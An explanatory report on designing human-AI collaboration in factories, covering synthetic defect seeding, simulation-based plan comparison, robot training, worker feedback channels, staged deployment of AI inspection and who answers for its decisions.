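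Seeding synthetic defects works only where inspectors judge photographs, since the defects do not exist on the physical part. The program should place the defect on a stored image and keep the inspector's answer out of the scrap count, the production record and the training labels. Otherwise, a correct "reject" could send a good part to scrap. The seeds should cover every known defect type and vary in difficulty. If they share an artefact, such as a slightly blurred edge, inspectors will learn to spot it.

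#### Whether to tell the inspectors

Airports already use a system of this kind, Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A screener who finds one learns immediately that it was a test. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose and screeners found the work more engaging at airports that adopted the system. The same images are also used to monitor screeners, who have to take remedial training if their monthly results fall below a standard.

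Becker and colleagues did not measure trust, so the effect of secret seeding on it is a matter of judgement. Inspectors are likely to find out, because someone will eventually look for a rejected part and find nothing wrong with it. They may then see the system as a trap, and may also start to dismiss strange-looking real defects as tests.

A plant can avoid most of this by telling inspectors that some images are synthetic and identifying each one right after they answer. Keeping the use of synthetic images secret would gain little. Even without feedback, students found more of the targets that were planted frequently, apparently because targets seemed more common, and feedback improved their results further. The plant should also say in advance who will see the scores and how they will be used.

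### Comparing plans before a decision

In a what-if run, a planner or operator enters an alternative to the AI's proposal, and a simulation estimates the outcome of each. Rožanec and colleagues include such runs in their architecture but do not report testing them with planners.

Suppose a planner must decide at 8:00 what a machine will do from 10:00. Orders A and C each take three hours. Order A needs a component that is due at 10:00 but might come at 13:00. Order A costs €300 for every hour it finishes after 14:00, and order C costs €100 for every hour it finishes after 15:00. The software proposes running A before C. The planner has heard that the supplier's lorry has broken down, so she prefers to run C first.

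| Plan | Component at 10:00 | Component at 13:00 | Average cost, 10% chance of delay | Average cost, 80% chance of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: A, then C | €100 | €1,000 | €190 | €820 |
| Planner: C, then A | €600 | €600 | €600 | €600 |
| Choose at 10:00 | €100 | €600 | €150 | €500 |

The software's plan is cheaper than the planner's as long as the chance of a delay is below 56%. If the software took 10% from past deliveries, its proposal was reasonable given that data. The run reduces the disagreement to the chance of a delay, about which the planner has newer information. It also shows that waiting to see whether the component arrives is better than both plans at either probability, provided that preparing the machine for both orders costs less than the €40 or €100 it saves.

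A real run involves more orders and more uncertainty. The simulation should start every plan from the same state of the plant and simulate each plan several hundred times with random breakdowns and delays. Using the same breakdowns for every plan makes the comparison fair. The screen should show the range of costs and the assumptions that matter most, and let the planner change those assumptions.

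Comparing a planner's proposal with the software's in a simulation is biased if the simulation and the software share the same assumptions. The software has already searched for the plan that does best under those assumptions, so its proposal will nearly always score better. A planner whose proposals always score worse may stop making them, even when they know something that is missing from the software. A good safeguard is for engineers to replay past weeks by entering the plans the plant followed and comparing the simulated costs with the real ones, especially for days when planners overruled the software.

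An operator can compare machine settings in the same way. If the AI proposes 215 °C and the operator prefers 205 °C, the simulation can estimate scrap and cycle time for both. Its estimates are least reliable for a temperature at which the machine has never run, because there are no data to check them against. In that case, a short trial on the machine provides better evidence than more simulated runs.

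### Training robots and rehearsing with them

Reinforcement learning lets a robot learn by trial and error. At each step, the program observes the situation, chooses a movement and receives a score, such as a point for a finished part or a large penalty for a collision. Over many attempts, it develops a policy, a rule for choosing the movement likely to bring the highest total score. In a simulation, a collision wastes computing time but does no physical damage. Rožanec and colleagues cite work that trained policies in this way to keep assembly lines productive despite machine failures.

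A policy can also exploit errors in the simulation. Suppose the simulated robot receives a person's position instantly, but the camera in the real cell supplies it 0.2 seconds late. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 32 centimetres in that time, so a robot that learned to pass 30 centimetres from people in the simulation could hit someone. Engineers can reduce this risk by varying the camera delay, friction, loads and people's movements during training, so that the policy does not depend on one exact value. The speed limits and hardware stops have to remain in place whatever the policy has learned.

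People are harder to simulate accurately than machines. At SmartFactoryKL, a test factory of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), researchers used wrist sensors to record more than ten participants following set workflows, with the aim of predicting what workers would do next. Someone who drops a tool or hurries to clear a jam may move differently, and the robot's response matters most at those moments.

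In virtual reality, workers can practise with the trained robot before they share space with it. They wear a headset, see the robot at full size and learn where it moves, how it signals and what happens when they step into its path. The XR5.0 project plans to combine such training with digital twins of workers and explainable AI. Its CORDIS description lists six pilot applications, including worker training, but sets out only aims, with no measurements of trust or safety behaviour.

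A good score in the headset would not prove that a worker is ready for the real robot. A virtual robot can't hurt anyone, so workers may stand closer to it than they would to a real one. If it always stops in time, they may also learn to rely on it too much. The rehearsal should include late stops and sensor failures, and teach workers what to do when they happen.

A plant can test whether rehearsal helps by randomly assigning new operators to the usual training with or without it. It can then observe both groups in the real cell, with the robot at reduced speed. Useful measures are how often operators enter the robot's zone, how close they come to the robot, how quickly they react to a warning and how many needless stops they cause. The plant should repeat the observations after a month, because early caution may fade.

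### Digital twins of workers

A digital twin of a worker combines stored information, such as age or experience, with live data from wearable sensors. STAR built such twins on a platform called Clawdite. According to SUPSI, the Swiss university that led this work, the partners applied it to quality control and to the navigation of mobile robots.

Inferring what a person is doing is simplest, because walking, lifting and fastening screws produce different wrist movements. Predicting the next movement is harder. Rožanec and colleagues cite research in which electrodes on the head detected a weak signal about 1.5 seconds before a movement and a strong one about 0.5 seconds before. That could give a robot time to slow down, but workers would have to wear the electrodes throughout the shift.

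Stress and fatigue are the least certain inferences. STAR's twin estimates them from body signals and personal characteristics. According to Rožanec and colleagues, the system suggests a break when an inspector seems to be under strain. When an inspector labels training images, the system also gives each label a confidence score based on the inspector's estimated state. But a fast heartbeat can come from heat, stairs or coffee as well as from stress, and a calm inspector can still mislabel an image.

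If a borderline part makes an inspector tense, the system may also give a low weight to a label that took the most thought. Training would then favour easy parts, from which the model learns less. A plant should use such scores to choose which labels need a second opinion, rather than to discount labels automatically.

Seeded defects are a more direct way to check an inspector's work. Rožanec and colleagues found that they could predict the quality of later labels, but only by using images whose correct label they already knew, which can be synthetic. If an inspector's results on these images get worse towards the end of a shift, the plant has a reason to offer a break without collecting heart-rate data. Body data are sensitive and subject to privacy law, and SUPSI itself notes that the ethical questions are still being debated.

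### The gap between simulation and reality

Researchers often measure how closely synthetic images resemble real ones with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a program compares the two collections:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_s\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\big)$$

μ is the average list of numbers for the real (r) or synthetic (s) images, and Σ describes how those numbers vary together. Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower score means a closer match, and identical collections score 0. On the Philips logos, the GAN scored 29.7 for interrupted prints, 39.5 for double prints and 40.8 for good ones.

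These scores have no fixed threshold, and they are unreliable when real defects are scarce. *ISP-AD* (2025), a paper presenting a collection of images from a factory floor, used the measure with 1,000 synthetic point defects but only 52 and 46 real ones. About fifty images are too few to estimate how 2,048 numbers per image vary together. Engineers can get a rough baseline by comparing two groups of real images, with the same group sizes as in the main comparison.

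The trained system should be judged by how it performs on real cases. If a detector finds 97% of synthetic scratches and 51 of 60 real ones (85%), the gap is 12 points. With only 60 real scratches, the true detection rate could lie anywhere between about 74% and 92%. The engineers should also train a second detector without the synthetic images and test it on the same 60 scratches. If it finds as many, the synthetic images have not improved detection, however realistic they look.

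The same approach works for other simulations. For a robot, engineers compare stopping distances and near misses in the simulation with those in the real cell. For a production plan, they compare predicted and actual delays. They need to repeat these comparisons after any change to the process, because the simulation may no longer match the plant.

#### Simulated workers

Researchers often test feedback systems with a simulated worker who is always right, as Abbas and colleagues did with their memory bank. Such tests overstate how much real workers' corrections would help.

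Even a few wrong answers greatly reduce the information a model receives. When a model is evenly undecided between "good" and "defective", a correct answer provides 1 bit of information. If 10% of the answers are wrong, each provides only 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits, where H is the binary entropy used to select uncertain cases. One hundred such answers provide about as much information as 53 perfect ones.

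The low-prevalence effect also weakens the audit sample, which consists almost entirely of good parts. If 1,000 audited parts include 10 defects, a perfect simulated worker finds all 10, while a person who misses 30% of defects finds 7 and labels the other 3 "good". Retraining on those wrong labels would teach the model that the defects it had missed were acceptable.

A more realistic test would give the simulated worker the error rates measured when inspectors check for seeded defects, with a separate rate for each defect type. The simulated worker would also make more errors towards the end of the shift and leave some questions unanswered. Rožanec and colleagues cite a simulation for training robots that already varied operators' performance by fatigue, shift and day of the week. Engineers could run the feedback loop with the lowest, average and highest error rates they have measured. If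 the model improves only with the lowest rates, the plant should reduce labelling errors before it collects more corrections.

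## Designing the feedback channel at the workstation

Some wrong labels come from the workstation rather than the inspector's judgement. An inspector wearing gloves may press the wrong button, or may pick the closest reason from a list that lacks the right one. Other corrections are accurate but of little use, because nobody can tell afterwards what the inspector objected to.

### What a worker can correct

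A worker may disagree with the output, the reason given for it, the recommended action or the rule behind that action.

| What is wrong | Operator checking a cooker hood | Planner checking a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "This hood is good" | "Demand will be 900, not 1,200" |
| Reason given | "The marked spot is an icon" | "Car sales do not affect this part" |
| Recommended action | "Polish it here instead of scrapping it" | "Send it with Thursday's lorry" |
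| Rule | "Marks this small are acceptable on the back edge" | "This customer takes only half pallets" |

A single "wrong" button doesn't distinguish an error in detecting a defect from an error in deciding what to do about it. An operator may agree that a hood is scratched but press the button because a colleague can polish the scratch out. If the system stores that answer as "good", engineers will train the detector to accept scratches.

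When an operator corrects the AI's output, the correction should immediately determine what happens to the part. Operators should also be able to propose new rules, but a quality engineer has to approve them because a new rule affects every later part.

Workers seldom get the chance to correct recommended actions such as schedules and task assignments, and a survey by Pereira and colleagues found hardly any research on systems that let them do so. Pereira and colleagues contrast a technical reason, "variable X1 drives fatigue", with an instruction to lower the bench so that the worker reaches overhead less. A worker can try the instruction and report whether it helped, but would struggle to dispute the statement about X1.

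### Buttons, overrides and silence

Workers give explicit feedback on purpose, by pressing a button, choosing a reason code, marking a region or speaking. A program infers implicit feedback from behaviour, such as an override or a lack of response. Implicit feedback takes none of the worker's time, but its meaning is often unclear. An operator who passes a flagged hood has overruled the alarm, but she may have done so because she recognised an icon or because the next hood was already waiting.

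A worker's lack of response is even harder to interpret. *Towards Active Learning Based Smart Assistant for Manufacturing* (Zajec, Rožanec and colleagues, 2021) describes a logistics assistant that lets planners edit demand forecasts and treats any displayed forecast they leave unedited as approved. Its model covered 516 combinations of material and client. Suppose a planner is shown all 516 forecasts, reads 50 and corrects five. The assistant would record 511 approvals, including 466 for forecasts she never read. If the unread forecasts are wrong as often as the ones she read, about 47 wrong forecasts would be recorded as approved.

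The program should therefore store "confirmed", "corrected", "opened without an answer" and "not opened" as separate states, and engineers should use only the first two as labels. A planner may open a forecast without checking it, for example because of a telephone call. To estimate how many unanswered forecasts are wrong, the plant can ask planners to confirm or correct a small random sample.

### The correction record

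The record has to preserve what the worker was responding to. Here is an invented example for a false alarm on a white hood.

| Field | Sample entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Hood 20417, white, line 2, 10:42, photograph | Lets others find the part and compare variants |
| Model version | Detector 3.2, cut-off 0.60 | Shows whether a later version still makes the error |
| Output | Defect, score 0.71 | Separates near misses from confident errors |
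| Explanation shown | Box around the lamp icon, saved as an image | Shows what may have influenced the worker |
| Worker's judgement | Good | Decides what happens to the hood and supplies a label |
| Reason | Printed icon | Groups similar errors |
| Confidence | Sure | Helps decide which labels need a second opinion |
| Later ground truth | Good, second inspection, 14 May | Shows whether the correction was right |

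The software can fill in the first four fields, so the worker supplies only the judgement, the reason and the confidence. It should save the explanation as the worker saw it, because a later version of the model may produce a different heatmap for the same photograph. If wrong corrections tend to follow one kind of heatmap, the display may be misleading workers.

The later test result needs its own field. If it overwrote the worker's judgement, the plant could no longer calculate how often corrections are wrong. An empty field means nobody has tested the part, so it isn't evidence that the worker was right.

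Two levels of confidence, "sure" and "not sure", are enough to start with. After testing a few hundred corrections, the plant can see whether the "sure" ones are right more often. If 98% of the "sure" corrections and 80% of the "not sure" ones prove right, it makes sense to send the "not sure" ones to another inspector. If both groups are right equally often, asking about confidence wastes time and the plant should drop the question.

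The record also needs a code identifying the worker, so that someone can reply. Managers could use the same code to rank workers by their corrections, so the plant should limit who can match codes to names. Another important reason for this limit is that automated tools for monitoring workers fall into high-risk regulatory classes, as Pereira and colleagues note.

### A logistics assistant with four panels

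The assistant by Zajec and colleagues came out of STAR and FACTLOG, another EU project. One panel lists each client's forecast, which the planner can change. Another shows the three factors that mattered most to the forecast according to LIME, a method that varies the inputs slightly and measures how the model's output changes. The planner can delete a factor that does not seem to explain the forecast.

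A third panel offers transport options, such as a lorry with enough free space or a new lorry. In the last panel, the planner explains her choice by picking a preset reason or typing her own. Developers can later add typed reasons to the preset list.

When a planner deletes a factor such as car sales, her meaning is ambiguous. She may mean that car sales do not affect demand for the part, which she can judge from experience, or that the model did not use car sales, which she cannot know. A button labelled "should not matter" would remove the ambiguity, and engineers could use the answer to correct what the model relies on.

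The assistant stores all this in a knowledge graph, a database that holds items and the labelled links between them. Suppose the forecast is 1,200 units and the assistant offers a choice of two lorries. It links both options to the forecast and saves them together as a snapshot of the list the planner saw. One link marks the option she selected, and another leads to the snapshot for her next decision. Her feedback is linked to the forecast, the explanation and the options. An engineer can therefore trace an odd transport booking back to the forecast that led to it.

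The whole list should be saved because a choice is hard to interpret without the alternatives. A planner may have picked a half-empty lorry because the only other one cost more. In the later version that Rožanec and colleagues describe in their architecture paper, the graph also stored options that planners had added. One planner could add a Thursday shuttle, for example, and help a colleague who didn't know about it.

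Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues (2021), in *XAI-KG*, filled such a graph with three years of daily shipments and a month of forecasts, 80,948 items in total. The shipments were real, but the researchers created the feedback themselves. Zajec and colleagues did not put their assistant into production, so they say they cannot assess the effect of its explanations and options. The work offers a sound way to store planners' answers but does not show whether busy planners would give them.

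*Actionable Cognitive Twins for Decision Making in Manufacturing* (2021) describes a related design that would ask users questions when the software detects an anomaly. The timing is good because the planner still remembers what happened, but the implemented version could not yet receive answers.

### Marking defects on the screen and on the part

*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* describes a Los Alamos tool in which the inspector judges each proposed outline separately from making her final decision on the part. She can dismiss an outline around a reflection and still reject the part for a nick elsewhere. Finished inspections become training data, so if the tool had only a single "reject" button, the reflection could be labeled as a defect in that data.

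Inspectors can also adjust the heatmap's threshold and smoothing while they work. This helps them examine a faint mark, but two inspectors may then see different outlines on the same photograph. A plant with a similar tool should store these settings in the record, or nobody will be able to reconstruct what the inspector saw.

The tool compares two outlines by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. In one example, a model's outline of a defect on a metal nut scored only 0.673 against the reference outline, although the model ranked defective pixels above good ones almost perfectly. The tool therefore also measures the distance between the outlines' centres. If the centres nearly match but the overlap is poor, the outlines probably differ only in where they place the defect's edge. The developers suggest using such comparisons to train new inspectors against cases that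 experts have reviewed, but they have not yet evaluated this.

Other inspectors hold the part in their hands and have no picture to mark. For them, Krumpek, Heimann and Krüger (2025), in *Physical Annotation for Automated Optical Inspection*, propose a pointer that works on the part itself:

1. The inspector traces the defect with the pointer while a tracking system records the position of its tip.
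2. The software converts each position into a point in the image from a camera 90 cm above the table.
3. A projector draws the mark on the part, so the inspector can check it.
4. The inspector puts the pointer aside and moves the part under the camera. The software follows the marked points from frame to frame and saves many labelled images.

For the horizontal position in the image, step 2 uses

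$$u=f\,\frac{X}{Z}+c$$

X is how far the tip lies to the side of the camera's axis, Z is its distance from the camera along that axis, f is the focal length in pixels and c is the horizontal centre of the image. If f is 3,500 pixels and Z is 900 mm, one millimetre on the part covers about 3.9 pixels.

In a preliminary test, three people traced shapes on a flat surface, with 90 repetitions in total. The deviation was 0.72 mm for regular shapes and 1.62 mm for irregular ones, or about 3 and 6 pixels in this example. Most defects are irregular, so the larger figure is the better guide. A deviation of that size is small enough for drawing a box around a dent, but too large for measuring the width of a hairline scratch. Operators in early trials valued the projected marks. Krumpek and colleagues have not yet evaluated whether the pointer saves time or is comfortable to use.

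A hundred images from one mark all show the same defect, so the model learns much less from them than it would from images of a hundred different scratches. If the inspector marks a harmless spot by mistake, all hundred images carry the wrong label.

### Noise, gloves and language

Speech leaves both hands free for the part. The survey of earlier work by Rožanec and colleagues includes a voice assistant for maintenance staff, designed on the premise that speaking is usually faster than writing. It also cites research in which filtering reduced the noise that interferes with voice commands in industrial settings. Planners could operate STAR's own logistics prototype by voice, but the team left for future work an interface that works in noisy plants. Voice input is therefore worth trying in a planning office or a quiet maintenance bay, but these findings are weak evidence that it would work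 in a noisy press shop.

A plant can test speech recognition itself by having workers with different accents speak 200 commands while the line is running, wearing their usual ear protection and masks. If the software mishears 5% of the commands, a worker who makes 40 corrections per shift will enter about two wrong ones. Limiting recognition to a short list of phrases reduces such errors, provided the phrases sound different. "Good" and "no good" are a bad pair, because noise that masks "no" reverses the meaning. The screen should display the recognised code, and the worker should confirm it with a button before the system stores it.

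Buttons have to suit the gloves worn at the station. A thick glove may cover two buttons at once, so "good" and "defective" should be far apart, and the worker needs an easy way to undo the last answer. If both hands are busy, a foot pedal can be used for the most common correction.

In plants where workers speak several languages, the system should store a code for each type of mark and display its name in the worker's own language, next to a photograph of a typical case. Two shifts will then use the same code for the same mark even if their words for it differ. Free comments will still need translating, and the plant has to plan for that.

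### Time to give corrections and time to read them

At the pace of the inspectors in Zug, a correction that takes 15 seconds uses up the time for three boards, so inspectors on a moving line will tend to skip it. For 40 corrections a shift, the total is

$$40\times 15\ \text{s}=600\ \text{s}=10\ \text{minutes}$$

This is about 2% of an eight-hour shift, or 120 boards. The plant has to schedule those minutes or lower the production target to match. It can also split the task so that the worker makes a two-second tap at the line and adds the reason later, beside the stored photograph. The total time stays the same, but only 80 seconds of it interrupt inspection.

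Reading the corrections can take longer than giving them. An engineer who spends one minute on each of 40 corrections per shift needs two hours a day in a plant with three shifts. Grouping the corrections by reason and variant saves most of this time. If 30 of the 40 concern icons on white hoods, the engineer can look through those 30 photographs in a few minutes and spend the rest of the time on the ten unusual ones.

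Each kind of correction needs a named person to read it and a deadline. The deadlines below are a reasonable starting point for a plant with daily production.

| Correction | Who reads it | By when | What the worker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Another inspector, for doubtful cases and a random sample | End of the shift | Whether the other inspector agreed |
| Reason given | Engineer responsible for the model | Before the next retraining | Whether the new version still makes the error |
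| Recommended action | Team leader or senior planner | Next working day | Whether the new option is now on the list |
| Rule | Quality engineer | Within a week | The new rule, or why the old one stays |

Designers can easily neglect the system's reply to a worker's feedback. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that people become frustrated and unsure what to do next when they cannot see how their feedback has changed a model. They may also expect bigger and faster changes than the model allows. If their feedback seems to have no effect, they can end up more frustrated than if they had never been able to give any.

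A useful reply therefore includes a date. An operator could learn that her 12 reports about the icon will be part of version 3.3, due on 3 June, and that the false alarms will continue until then. If the second inspector found a scratch beside the icon, the operator should see the photograph with the scratch marked, which may help her spot the next one.

### What giving feedback does to trust

Asking workers for corrections may also change their opinion of the AI. The main experiments on this did not involve factory workers, and their results seem at first to conflict.

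In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people recruited online reviewed boxes that a system had supposedly drawn around faces. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong. Others also corrected the boxes, and the researchers told them the system would learn from this. Every participant saw 18 errors in 90 images, regardless of their responses. Those who corrected boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even in the version where its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%.

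That experiment could not separate the effect of correcting the system from the effect of believing that it was learning. The 2026 study tested the two separately with 107 participants, including two groups from the earlier data, and kept the system's accuracy at 80%. Telling people that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time, but their trust and their estimates of its accuracy did not differ significantly from those of the others. The abstract states that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, which is true of the 2020 experiment, but the new tests do not show this.

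Honeycutt and colleagues then tested a more subjective task. A program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. Some participants could replace these with words they considered more relevant. In two experiments, with 144 people recruited online and 94 students, giving feedback had no significant effect on participants' trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy. Participants in every group thought the program was getting better, although it was not.

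The researchers suggest that fixing an obvious mistake makes people remember it, while choosing words feels more like teaching the program their own view. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. For instance, the word list explained the program's decision, while a box around a face explains very little.

In the three studies of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants had an incentive to forecast well and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even within severe limits, and they performed better as a result.

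These findings are compatible because trust and reliance can differ. A planner who remembers fixing five forecasts may think the software mediocre but still prefer it to forecasting from scratch, because she can fix its mistakes. The corrections also served different purposes. Dietvorst's participants changed forecasts they were about to use, while Honeycutt's corrected boxes for a system that did not change.

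Inspection resembles the face task, since most marks are clearly defects or clearly not. Inspectors who handle only alarms also get a distorted view of the AI's accuracy. When defects are rare, most alarms can be false even if the AI is right on 98% of all parts. The plant can display the AI's overall accuracy, based on later tests, beside the alarms. It should also let each correction determine what happens to the part being inspected, which gives inspectors some of the control that Dietvorst's participants had.

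### Signs that the channel is failing

When workers choose "other" for most corrections, the listed reasons probably do not match what they see, or "other" is the quickest button to reach. Someone should read 50 of the comments. If 20 mention reflections, the list needs a code for reflections. If the comments are empty, the list may be too long for the time available, and removing unused codes will help more than adding new ones. The same problem exists when nearly everyone picks the top entry, but it is harder to notice because the data look complete.

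A drop in corrections after a few weeks may mean that the detector has improved or that operators have stopped reporting its mistakes. Suppose operators correct 40 false alarms a shift in the first week, and a second inspection of all flagged hoods finds 44 false alarms. By the sixth week, they correct only five. If the second inspection now finds six, the detector has improved. If it still finds 44, the operators have stopped reporting most of them. Good hoods in the scrap would mean that operators now accept the false alarms. If there are none, the operators are still overruling the detector but no longer recording it, and the plant should check whether anyone ever replied to their corrections.

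One shift may also correct alarms that another accepts. If the day shift corrects 30 of 100 alarms on white hoods and the night shift corrects five, both should judge the same 40 stored photographs. If they disagree on those too, they are applying different standards, and the quality engineer has to decide which is right. If they agree, the cause is more likely at the station, such as poorer lighting, a faster line or a supervisor who discourages overrides. Until the plant knows the cause, engineers should keep both shifts' labels for these hoods out of the training data. Otherwise the next version of the detector will follow whichever shift sent in more corrections.

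## Introducing the system on a line and monitoring it

Even after testing its detector, explanations and feedback channel separately, a plant may not know how they will work together at full line speed. It can limit the risk by increasing the AI's influence in stages. The quality manager should write down the conditions for moving between stages before the first stage starts, because people who have paid for a system tend to interpret unclear results in its favor.

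### Four stages

| Stage | What happens | Move forward when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The AI scores every part, but nobody on the line sees the scores | The AI finds at least as many confirmed defects as the inspectors, on every common variant | Scores shift after a change of camera, light or part; engineers fix the cause and start counting again |
| Advice | Workers see the output and explanation and make every decision | Errors and labour cost less per 1,000 parts than before | Workers miss more defects than they did without the AI |
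| Automatic decisions for clear cases | The AI passes or rejects clear cases and refers the rest | Missed defects stay within the agreed limit; the plant can then automate more cases | Missed defects exceed the limit; workers again judge every part of that variant |
| Continued audit | Inspectors check a random sample of automatic decisions | Results match the model's probabilities for several months; the sample can shrink | A new variant, model version or customer complaint appears; the sample returns to its original size |

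The audit starts when the AI begins making automatic decisions and continues for as long as it makes them. Quality, production and the workers' representatives should jointly decide whether to move to the next stage. One named person on each shift should be able to order a return to an earlier stage without a meeting, because that has to happen quickly.

Silent running compares the AI with the inspectors, who also miss defects. Suppose the plant retests every part that either of them rejects. Out of 20,000 parts, both find 149 real defects, the AI alone finds a = 37 and the inspectors alone find b = 11. If their misses are independent, the number of defects that both missed is about

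$$\frac{a\,b}{c}=\frac{37\times 11}{149}\approx 3$$

where c is the number that both found. There are then about 200 defects in total, of which the AI found 93% and the inspectors 80%. The true number is probably higher, because a faint flaw is hard for both to detect. Retesting a random sample of the parts that both passed gives a rough check.

Only the advice stage shows how workers respond to the output, and it should last long enough for the novelty to wear off. The next step, automating a decision that people used to make, is the largest. IIoT World's *What Makes Industrial AI Trustworthy?* summarises a 2026 industry panel with speakers from Bosch and the chemicals company Albemarle, who called this step "a different game" that requires much more validation.

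The stages also suit other decisions, with some changes. A forecasting model can run silently while planners work as before, but a monthly forecast gives only 12 results per product a year. For a robot, a new model runs silently when the existing safety system stays in control and the stops the new model would have triggered are only logged.

### Why proof takes so long

Before the AI passes parts that no worker sees, the plant needs an upper limit on the share of defective parts it would miss. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of missing none of n defective parts is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

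$$(1-m)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Upper bound on the miss rate | Defective parts needed, none missed | Products at a 1% defect rate | Days at 5,000 products a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 6,000 | about 1 |
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300,000 | 60 |

At a defect rate of 0.1%, the figures in the last row become 3 million products and 600 days. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the plant would need about 4,700 defective products instead of 3,000. The plant also has to know which products are defective, which usually means testing all of them. If inspectors label the products, the bound covers only the kinds of defect that inspectors notice.

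The count applies to only one version of the model. If engineers retrain it every month on workers' corrections, a plant that needs 60 days of production to prove a bound will never finish. The plant can instead store images of defective parts over several years and test each new version on them, which takes minutes. The images must match the current camera and lighting, and the test doesn't measure how well the model detects new kinds of defect. Engineers can also retrain less often and let corrections accumulate.

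Many plants do not need a miss-rate bound as low as 0.1%. The AI in Zug missed 2 of 28 defects (about 7%), and the workers who saw only its score missed 18%. A plant with similar inspectors could improve on its present process with a miss rate of several per cent. A supplier of brake parts may need the strict bound, and may do better to keep a second inspection than to wait for proof that the system meets it.

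### What industrial pilots have reported

None of the STAR components was in production when Rožanec and colleagues described them in 2022. The three pilots that followed covered more than eight use cases, according to the project's final report on CORDIS.

CORDIS's *People-first approach helps build trust in manufacturing AI* describes the pilots, including the one in the Philips factory, where the inspection system consulted people when it was uncertain. The article says this increased efficiency at no extra cost and made the AI's training faster and better, and gives no figures for either. The 2022 paper forecasts that automating the handling, inspection and labelling of shavers could speed up the work by more than 40%, but the published measurements from the Philips work come from experiments with stored images.

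The second pilot took place at IBER-OLEFF in Portugal, which makes air vents for cars. Orders vary from month to month, so the plant often has to adapt its lines. According to the project manager, explanations helped operators understand how automation could make the lines more flexible. The article does not mention how many operators took part or whether anyone tested their understanding.

At the DFKI test plant, robots learned in simulation to move around people, and the project reports "no collisions observed". The article does not give the number of runs, so it is unclear how strong this evidence is. Even if there were 100 runs without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as 3% per run. The technical coordinator concluded that the robots were good enough for real use and workers would need training, particularly in reading dashboards. The partners were still developing their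 prototypes into products when the article appeared.

The clearest measurement from a working line is still Silverline's reduction from three operators to one. Other recent accounts come from companies and their advisers. *The Best Manufacturers Build AI with Workers, Not for Them* (Countryman, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ford gave operators cameras and mobile devices with AI to help them find defects. Supervisors tracked how fast teams dealt with problems and how often operators confirmed or corrected the system. Both measures are sensible, but the article does not publish the results.

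The same article describes a food-processing plant whose waste was almost twice the industry average. Operators helped design a dashboard that recommended when to adjust line speed and seasoning. Yield improved within weeks, and workers accepted the system more readily. Countryman and colleagues attribute the acceptance to involving operators in the design and training them on the line. Both explanations are plausible, but the plant had no comparison line, and a visible drop in waste could have persuaded workers by itself.

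### Who may overrule the AI and who answers for it

One line worker told Countryman and colleagues that, as tasks become automated, it is not always clear which decisions are still the worker's responsibility. A plant can prevent this confusion by writing down who may make which decisions. An inspector should be able to overrule the AI on the part in front of her, and a shift leader should be able to switch it off for a whole variant. Anyone should be able to stop a machine that could hurt someone. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work forbids employers to penalise workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger.

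Deciding whether to stop a line over a quality problem is harder, because stopping reduces output and nobody is in danger. Toyota's car plants have long handled this in two steps. A worker pulls a cord to call the team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the station. An inspector who suspects that the detector is passing scratched parts could call for help in the same way.

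The speakers on the panel with Bosch and Albemarle recommended leaving existing responsibilities in place, and Rožanec and colleagues also hold planners responsible whatever the forecast. This is fair as long as people have the time and information to judge for themselves. It becomes unfair if a supervisor reprimands inspectors for wrong overrides but never for following a wrong output, because an inspector who is 90% sure that the AI is wrong is then still safer following it. The plant should examine both mistakes in the same way, and blame an individual only for ignoring the procedure.

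The manufacturer is liable to the customer for a defective product, no matter which inspector or program passed it. Whether the manufacturer can recover money from the inspector depends on national law. German labour courts, for example, do not make employees pay for damage caused by slight negligence.

Production targets can leave inspectors too little time to use their right to overrule the AI. Suppose an inspector has to judge 5,500 parts in an eight-hour shift. At five seconds each, this takes 27,500 of the 28,800 seconds available and leaves less than 22 minutes, before any breaks. If an override takes 30 seconds, she has time for 43 of them. A detector with the false-alarm rate from Zug would produce about 94 false alarms, so she would have to accept more than half of them or miss her target. In the log, she would appear to agree with the AI most of the time, even if she had accepted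 those false alarms only for lack of time.

The plant should make this calculation before the advice stage and allow for stops as well as overrides, so that the team that reports a fault does not lose its bonus for the lost output.

### Consultation and training

The OECD surveyed 5,334 workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries in early 2022. Workers whose employers trained them or consulted them about new technology reported better results from AI more often than others. The survey cannot show that consultation caused the difference, because employers that consult workers may also be better in other ways. It also took place before chatbots became common at work.

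A newer but much weaker source on factory workers is an article by Countryman and colleagues, who all work for the consultancy Accenture. It draws on Accenture's unpublished study of video diaries by 85 frontline workers in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than three-quarters were dissatisfied with their training, and many did not know whether they would have a place in the factory of the future. The article does not explain how Accenture chose the participants, so the share of dissatisfied workers may be very different among factory workers in general. Accenture also advises companies on such projects.

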